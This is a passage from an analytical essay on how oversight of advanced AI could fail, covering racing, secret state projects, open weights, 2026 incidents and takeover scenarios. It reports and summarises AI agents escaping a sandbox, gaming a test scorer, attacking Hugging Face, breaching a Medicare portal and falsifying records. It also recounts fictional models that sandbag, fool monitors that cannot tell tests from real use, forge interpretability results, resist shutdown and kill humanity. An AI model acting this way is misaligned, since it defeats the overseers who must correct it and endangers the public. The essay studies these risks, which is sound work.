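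A national minimum standard would interrupt this pathway. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, originally barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of its sponsors published a revised plan that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had just won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But Trump could veto a bill, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override him. A serious accident might also change minds, and in the September article Garekar judged major safety legislation unlikely before one.

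### A secret state project

A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power may not want to leave its development to companies. In Barnett and Scher's account of a US National Project, the government first helps domestic companies protect their models and restricts exports. It then becomes heavily involved in development and probably aims for superintelligence, perhaps by automating AI research. If the system did what its developers intended, the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to suppress every competing project and perhaps force other states to accept its terms.

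Public oversight ends when the government classifies the work, because journalists, independent evaluators and most legislators can no longer see it. Officials may still supervise the project closely, but this oversight is in-house, since they answer to the government that is building the AI. Secrecy also makes the loss of oversight harder to notice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes robust public debate about the risks harder.

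A state project would have some advantages over the present arrangement. One authority could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading, which is why Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low. Officials with legal powers could also demand the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. But they would be judging their own government's project while believing that a delay could make it lose the race.

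Barnett and Scher point out that, to succeed, the project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its models out of terrorists' hands, avoid war, prevent misalignment and stop its own leaders from seizing power. Legislators could intervene before a failure by making its funding depend on review by people outside its chain of command. So far there is less evidence for this pathway than for the weakening of rules, though a secret project might leave few public traces. Private companies still built America's leading models at the end of 2026, and the White House accord relies on them to improve their own controls.

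### Sabotage as a substitute for oversight

A rival state might try to stop such a project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), describes a situation in which each great power watches the other's AI projects and threatens to disrupt any that come close to a dangerous level. If the threats are believable, both sides hold back and neither has to carry them out. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage is similar.

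Foreign spies would then provide a rough kind of oversight, since they could see a project, judge it and have it stopped. But they would act for their own government, and the public in either country would have no say.

Barnett and Scher's main objection is about timing, because a state must be able to discover and disrupt a dangerous project before its rival gains a decisive advantage. Doing this in time is plausible while training a frontier model requires many thousands of advanced chips, but that requirement could change, and an intelligence explosion would leave less time to act. Security also has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to spy on the project and damage it.

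Sabotage could also start a war. Barnett and Scher suggest that reliable deterrence may eventually need so much mutual monitoring that it resembles a negotiated off switch. The best argument for deterrence over negotiating an off switch directly is that threats require less cooperation than a treaty, which matters if the two governments do not trust each other.

### Models that anyone can download

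Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that others need to run the model. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot see what users do with these copies or withdraw them. A regulator then has to deal with an unknown number of users instead of one company.

Barnett and Scher expect the Light-Touch trajectory to include the open release of highly capable models, which could help malicious users develop biological weapons. Even a model that is useless for weapons could be dangerous if it helped more groups do frontier AI research. This would increase the number of teams in the race model and make a coordinated pause harder. Theft could have a similar effect. Barnett and Scher predict that companies will build advanced systems before they can protect them from hostile states, which will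 steal them.

No one can stop an open model once it is released, but outsiders can examine its capabilities more easily than those of a closed model. METR could therefore assess DeepSeek's and Qwen's models without those companies' help.

Some people would accept this loss and invest heavily in defensive technology, a strategy known as defensive acceleration. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because they think biological weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more hopeful about defence in general, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones. How well defence works may depend on the threat, since a software company can fix a flaw far faster than a health service can vaccinate a population.

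The surest way to interrupt this pathway is to test a model before anyone publishes its weights and to withhold them if the model is dangerous. Once the weights are public, measures have to target the chips or the users, and laws aimed at large developers may cover neither. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, so somebody who adapts a downloaded model using little computation would probably fall outside it. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that Amodei's legislative proposal leaves the threshold to a regulator, whose decision would determine whether developers of open models have to comply.

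Open models also have to become capable enough to do catastrophic harm. If they stay behind the frontier, governments get some warning of what the public will soon be able to download. The warning may be short, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

### The race in 2026

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 partly supports the race model. In February the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in the worked case, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

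Anthropic and OpenAI later slowed some of their work. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first.

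*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The model allows for such a delay, since a leading company can use part of its lead for safety. A pause by a company far behind would be much harder to reconcile with the model.

The delay may have had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic continued its other research. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He was more impressed by another of Anthropic's commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company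 will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months.

Outsiders cannot confirm that the pretraining delay took place. Techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors, so Anthropic at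 least disclosed this risk to them before it presented the delay to the public as leadership on safety.

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He called for embedded evaluators, for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and for governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states.

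Amodei accepts that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom but believes a "race to the top" can counteract it. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, he says, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and competitors then copy the practice to attract staff. Armstrong and colleagues' model includes no such reward for safety. Amodei concedes that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own account of hiring at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

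Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competitors. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees because companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while AI regulation has become a very public argument. Self-interest and sincere concern would both lead a company to ask for rules that bind its rivals, so the request alone doesn't show which motive is stronger.

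The companies may not be free to solve the problem by themselves, because a joint slowdown by competitors could count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose one because its sales depend on continued AI construction. By the end of November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders were again calling for limits, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that the Democratic victories and public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

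Lifland thinks American legislation would not be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Their disagreement depends largely on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China would allow.

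## How could oversight exist and still fail?

Oversight can fail even when companies and governments keep it in place. Reviewers may fall behind the AI systems they supervise, or judge those systems by the wrong measure. They may end up serving the people they are supposed to check. In the long run, institutions may depend on AI so heavily that human overseers have no practical way to refuse it. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provide some evidence of how such failures begin.

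### Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test, ExploitGym, asks an AI agent to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep each agent alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had instead communicated through a shared software store, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

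OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity then crashed the software store on 4 July. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator access. They closed the route and rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the message board. The leaders handling the incident had not grasped why the board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

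The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, although its co-founder later said publicly that the company had suspected a leading AI developer, DW reports. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part only because agents had also broken into its systems, which set off an alarm on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. This chronology is OpenAI's own account, because the investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did not cover how OpenAI had detected or handled the attack.

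The Medicare incident happened earlier and took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI's Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime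 minister on 1 September without mentioning the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Earliest reported warnings inside OpenAI | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | The review that found the breach |
| Who discovered the breach | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
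| When OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| When the public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister |

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone, and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

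Oversight failed at different points in the two cases. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had seen the behaviour and had the power to stop it, but they misjudged its importance. In the Medicare case, nobody noticed for weeks. Then, for about another month, only OpenAI knew, so the Australian government could neither judge the incident nor respond to it.

Neither case came close to causing a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of attempts to pass a test, and some agents declined to join it. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to keep its access while people tried to remove it, and do far more damage.

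On 4 August a group of American State Attorneys General (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence and warned that it might have broken state and federal law. In November Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI also became quicker to report, and told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. But all of these corrections came after the event, and that delay was tolerable only because the damage was small.

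### When work outruns review

AI agents can work faster than people can check their work. During the July attack, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. As the work grows, reviewers examine only a sample and hand the rest to AI monitors, so they see little except what the monitors pass on. Anthropic's staff are already in this position, reading at most one record in a million.

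In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why oversight might fail. He worries that training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers select systems that score well in training, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well, because then it gets used. Such a system may therefore appear compliant when people examine it.

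Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking AI systems to an immune system. These attempts work only while the people or programs doing the suppressing understand more than the system they are trying to control. Once AI can outthink people, AI has to do this work too. Because the AI monitors come from the same kind of training, they may also seek influence or miss the same faults. People could then have monitors everywhere without knowing whether to trust them.

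In Christiano's account, the breakdown might come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail under the strain, which makes conditions stranger for the rest, and more fail. People cannot recover if they no longer know how to manage without these systems. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He sees some hope in the fact that developers improve their models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything from seeking influence.

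The investigations of 2026 show how much checking already depends on AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI's search for other incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data. Information Age reports that, the week before the Australian hearing, the company said its models were helping with this work on some 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

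Using AI to check AI may still work. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not applied them to the tests in which the attack began. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the monitoring system the company had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, OpenAI needed to switch on a tool it already had, rather than find people who could read faster. A monitor can also read the agent's reasoning, and it does not have to be cleverer than the agent to recognise an intrusion.

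OpenAI made that estimate itself, with hindsight. An alert would not have been enough, because people received one on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told its responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. This would remove the delay in waiting for people to respond, but people would depend even more on the monitors being right.

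How much this matters depends on whether the monitors and the agents fail in the same way. If a monitor misses one dangerous action in ten, adding a second would cut the misses to one in a hundred if its weaknesses were unrelated to the first's, but would not help if they were identical. Developers who build their monitors from the models they are checking cannot assume they will get the lower rate.

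### When a measure replaces the real aim

Overseers can also review everything promptly and still steer towards the wrong goal. Christiano compares persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves a vote. A campaign can test thousands of messages and keep whichever wins the most votes. It is harder to measure whether a voter has chosen well, so trial and error is much less useful for helping voters decide. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, and Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

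People would choose measures that stand in for what they care about. A police force might direct its AI systems to reduce reported crime and make residents feel safer. At first, the simplest way to do this might be to prevent crime. Later, the systems might get better figures by discouraging complaints and hiding failures. Officials could notice this and correct the measure, but the systems would then find ways around the new one.

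Christiano thinks such corrections would succeed for a while. Eventually the arrangement would become too complicated for people to understand, and they would need AI to design the corrections too, again by trial and error against a measurable target. Companies would report profits, officials would report progress, and many people really would be getting richer. Experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano doubts that everyone would recognise the failure at a single moment, and he calls this ending "going out with a whimper".

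The Hugging Face attack is a small example of a measure failing to serve its purpose. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could exploit software, so it counted the flags they produced. The test had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of them correctly, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they kept going because they had read about the test online and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

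In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents would have gained nothing from the attack. A model that just submitted the flags would have received a high score that was weak evidence of its ability to do the tasks. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. The training had reinforced the cheating, and the company thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the later test.

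In this case, people could still find the error by comparing the score with the record of what the agents did. Christiano's pathway requires a world where nobody can make that comparison. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, questions whether such a world is likely enough to worry about, though its author does not claim the objections are decisive.

One reason to doubt Christiano's argument is that companies, schools and police forces pursued misleading targets long before machine learning, and journalists, courts and voters corrected at least some of the damage. AI could help them do this. For example, a city could use AI to interview thousands of residents about crime instead of relying on the number of complaints. The argument depends on AI improving the pursuit of targets faster than it improves people's ability to judge the results. That is plausible,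 because developers can train AI to meet a target, but nobody has shown that the gap must keep widening.

### When overseers serve the wrong people

An overseer may understand an AI system well and still not act in the public's interest. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because a regulator that needs a company's information, or a government that wants its investment, may become reluctant to upset the company.

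Independent investigators can feel this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew a damaging report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and had the right to redact non-public information. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and that these investigations would need deeper access and could take weeks or months.

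People inside a company are even easier to influence. OpenAI did not disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and it confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) writes that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. If the employees are right, in-house overseers knew about the problem and could not tell the people who might have acted on it.

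Australia's response shows that regulatory capture is not inevitable. The government wants American AI companies to invest in the country (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*), yet it questioned them in public and then proposed penalties. But the proposals are not law, and the companies have had little time so far to lobby against the details.

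A small group could go further and use AI to seize power. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this obstacle even in an established democracy. The danger arises once AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup.

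The simplest way for oversight to fail is through someone who already holds office. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the president, and might present each step as a way to save money. The courts and the legislature would still exist, but nobody would enforce their decisions against the president.

The head of an AI project could instead build a secret loyalty into systems that other institutions then adopt. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a takeover while everyone else, including their overseers, had only weaker systems.

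The main reason to doubt that such a coup would succeed is that the plotters' opponents would also have AI. At the end of 2026, the leading American companies were usually only a few months apart, so no small group had exclusive access to a decisive capability. An intelligence explosion could create a much larger lead, but only if rivals failed to catch up or intervene. Someone planning to give an AI system a secret loyalty would also have to hide it from colleagues and from every customer who tested the system.

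The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely too heavily on those tests, because OpenAI took weeks to understand behaviour that its staff had already seen and nobody had planted. No known coup has depended on AI. Equally capable AI would make legislators, courts and auditors harder to overpower, but it would not protect them from a loyalty hidden in their own systems.

### When institutions no longer need people

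People could also lose their influence without a plot or even a technical failure. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, emigrate or refuse an order, which gives them some influence between elections.

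AI would do people's work for less money, which would weaken their influence over companies and governments. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and a ministry automates its decisions because this is quicker. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies then loses less by ignoring its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. Citizens may keep the right to vote, but AI systems draft the policies they choose between, select the information they use to choose, and carry out the chosen policies. Each of these changes might be legal and popular, but together they could leave people with no effective way to withdraw their consent.

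Reversing the process would become harder over time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the process to handing work to 100 billion employees who together are far more powerful than humanity. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them if they tried to take it back. In *What failure looks like*, he imagines military leaders whose automated forces ignore an order. The leaders try to respond, but they need automated systems for that too.

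OpenAI's search through its own records involves a mild form of this dependence. The company realistically needs AI to find out what its agents have done, because no team of people could read 50 petabytes of records. This is still far from disempowerment, since people decided to begin the search and can act on the results.

If AI systems reliably do what people want, it is less clear why anyone would lose control. People could ask their AI advisers to warn them about a loss of influence and help them prevent it. They would not necessarily need jobs to be safe, either. Retired people can live on pensions and savings because the law protects their claims. The change would also be gradual, which should give voters time to object.

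This objection only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues' argument. An AI system that faithfully serves a company or a ministry may not serve the public, and the law protects pensioners only as long as institutions enforce it. Having more time may not help much if people disagree about whether they are losing anything, as Christiano expects they would while incomes are rising. He also expects any state that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily. The same pressure leads teams in the race model to cut their precautions.

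A state could resist by keeping people in the positions where a refusal matters most, such as the army, the courts and the tax office. Whether it could sustain this would depend on how much worse people were at those jobs than AI, and on whether rival states accepted the same limits.

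## What happens in the best-known scenarios?

Most of the best-known stories about losing control of AI start inside a company whose AI systems already do much of its research. The most detailed is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month to a vote on whether to keep using a suspect model, then splits into two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues offered the story as their best guess at the future and said that neither ending was a recommendation.

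### What OpenBrain knows and whom it tells

OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that is good at AI research. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 lets it improve its training methods 50 percent faster than its staff could without AI. American competitors are three to nine months behind, and DeepCent, China's leading company, is about six. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written specification of how they should behave, but it can't check whether a model has adopted those principles or only learned to look as if it had. The company still assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests.

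In January 2027 the safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other computers and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release the model but keeps using it for research, where it triples the pace of progress. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years.

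OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the White House in February because the executive branch is practically the only body that could stop the company, and it might find out anyway. Officials are most interested in cyberwarfare. A staffer drafts a memo with options up to full nationalisation, but the President's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. China then steals the model. The government adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, but their priority is preventing another theft, so they do little to check whether the model is safe.

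The next decision is to have Agent-3, built in March, reason in long strings of numbers instead of words. This makes it more capable, but researchers struggle to follow its thoughts. People need several days to check one day of its work, so they rely on Agent-2 to help supervise it. In May, OpenBrain's new security rules push out some employees sympathetic to AI safety, because the company fears they will talk to the press. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined deployment as external release, so the institute learns nothing. Real laws modelled on product regulation have a similar gap for models used only inside a company.

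Competitors realise in July how far behind they are and ask for immediate regulation, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support. OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 after giving outside evaluators a week with it. Their preliminary results suggest that it would be extremely dangerous if anyone stole and retrained it.

By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, rewarded answers that only looked honest as much as honest ones. *AI 2027* describes it as having drives to continue research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, with almost no concern for people. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity, and the less capable Agent-3 supervises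 it.

The safety team notices that Agent-4 does better on some alignment research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using its intelligence to do the work badly. Tools that roughly detect what a model is thinking about also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Each result could have an innocent explanation. The team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until they know more, but the leadership hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind.

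### A vote of six to four

In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control but no longer is. The committee provides little outside oversight, because some members run the project and the others belong to an administration that believes stopping would mean a catastrophic loss to China.

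Worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give away America's lead. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

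If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following the company's specification. Agent-5 helps design the system that monitors it, works out which evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure that none appears. It also supplies a tool for reading AI thoughts that passes every test but falsely shows Agent-5's thoughts to be harmless. The committee gives Agent-5 more independence. China, now three months behind and frightened of misalignment, offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning.

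*AI 2027* puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, when the economy is booming and most people are optimistic. The American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree to work together. They arm both countries, then negotiate a peace under which a new AI, Consensus-1, replaces both systems. Inspectors confirm that each side has made the replacement, but Consensus-1 serves the two AI systems that designed it. In 2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

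### What oversight changes

After the vote to slow down, Agent-4 keeps running because the faction that wants to go faster is still strong. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so half a million of them have to message each other in English, which weaker AI models can read in full. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times as much expertise and a wider range of opinion.

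The enlarged team isolates older versions of Agent-4 and asks each the same questions about its research. They all claim that the work is too complicated for humans. Because they can't coordinate, they contradict each other when the researchers press them on details. The team concludes that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand the inside of an AI system and was hiding this so it could use the knowledge on its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

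The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, so its overseers would see if it were plotting. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, and it is still misaligned. But the overseers can see how its thoughts depart from the specification, try another training method and compare the results. After many attempts, they produce Safer-2, which has the intended aims.

Training a less capable model narrows OpenBrain's lead. To protect that lead, the President effectively closes the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. Some of the other companies' executives join the committee. All committee members must now approve any change to the AI's specification, and each can read the records of everybody's conversations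 with the most powerful models. These rules make it hard for one member to use the AI against the others, but they give much less protection to people outside the committee.

The public gets a version of the superintelligent Safer-4 that has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. During the 2028 election, the opposition candidate says that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President answers that Congress is too slow, and wins. Poverty disappears, but a very small group of people controls the AI, and the world ends up with a government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

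The slowdown doesn't last either. By April 2028 AI systems have written most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind, which was also the argument for keeping Agent-4. It turns out well here because Safer-4 happens to have the right aims, which the researchers believe but can't confirm. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in this ending.

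### When the overseers are already beaten

OpenBrain's committee gets to decide while it could still stop the AI, but nobody gets that chance in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by the AI safety researcher Clymer. In the story, a company called OpenEye has a model, U3, that writes almost all of the company's code by October 2025. By the end of that year, most of OpenEye's experiments run without a human requesting them, and employees skim perhaps 1 percent of the experiments.

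OpenEye uses copies of U3 to monitor U3, and tests these monitors by staging fake rebellions and checking whether they report them. This stops working in March 2026, because a rebelling copy can prove to a monitor that it is not part of a test by mentioning facts or choosing strategies that no human would have thought of. The monitor then stays quiet. U3 takes over the company's computers and begins to falsify experimental results, including the evidence staff use to judge U3. It makes promising methods of reading its thoughts look worthless and useless ones seem to work.

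Governments do oversee AI development in Clymer's scenario. An executive order bans human-level AI without safeguards, security agencies test the companies' defences, and officials attend training runs. The United States and China agree not to deploy AI far above the level of OpenEye's commercial product, but the agreement exempts military uses and small-scale research, which leaves room for U3, the system at the centre of the scenario. A competitor's AI correctly accuses U3 of being misaligned, but officials ignore the accusation because they reasonably suspect that companies that are behind want to make the leader look reckless.

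U3 sends copies of itself abroad through foreign intelligence services and uses forged intelligence to start a war between the United States and China. It then releases an engineered pandemic, and by January 2027 only 3 percent of humanity is alive. U3 keeps the survivors under glass domes. Clymer calls this his "worst nightmare" rather than a prediction, and doesn't expect AI to progress so fast or be so hard to control. He also says within the story that a superhuman villain is difficult for a 22-year-old programmer to write, and that his guesses are probably wildly off. The story's dates are inconsistent, since the war begins in July 2026 but the pandemic, which breaks out two weeks later, is dated June. The early steps, in which staff read less and trust AI monitors more, are much easier to defend than the later ones, in which U3 makes no mistake that anyone manages to act on.

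"Take-Off" is the most extreme of five futures in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its overseers are in much the same position, but it describes a state of the world and has hardly any plot. From 2029, leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all mental tasks. A partnership between the American government and the country's leading companies controls these systems. Close allies, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public waits longer.

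During training, the leading AI system in "Take-Off" picks up a goal of resisting human control, and its developers don't notice. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each such incident seems isolated and each repair seems to work, so officials dismiss the concerns and give the system control of critical infrastructure. People still sign off on major decisions, but they struggle to understand the system's recommendations and almost always approve them. The scenario stops before any catastrophe, but its outlook to 2040 lists what might follow, from damaged infrastructure to a threat to humanity's existence.

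The Government Office for Science left any action by the British government out of its scenarios so that officials could use them to test their own policies. Britain's helplessness in "Take-Off" is therefore an assumption of the exercise, which readers in government are supposed to challenge. The office also gave no probabilities for the scenarios.

### Does only one side get the technology?

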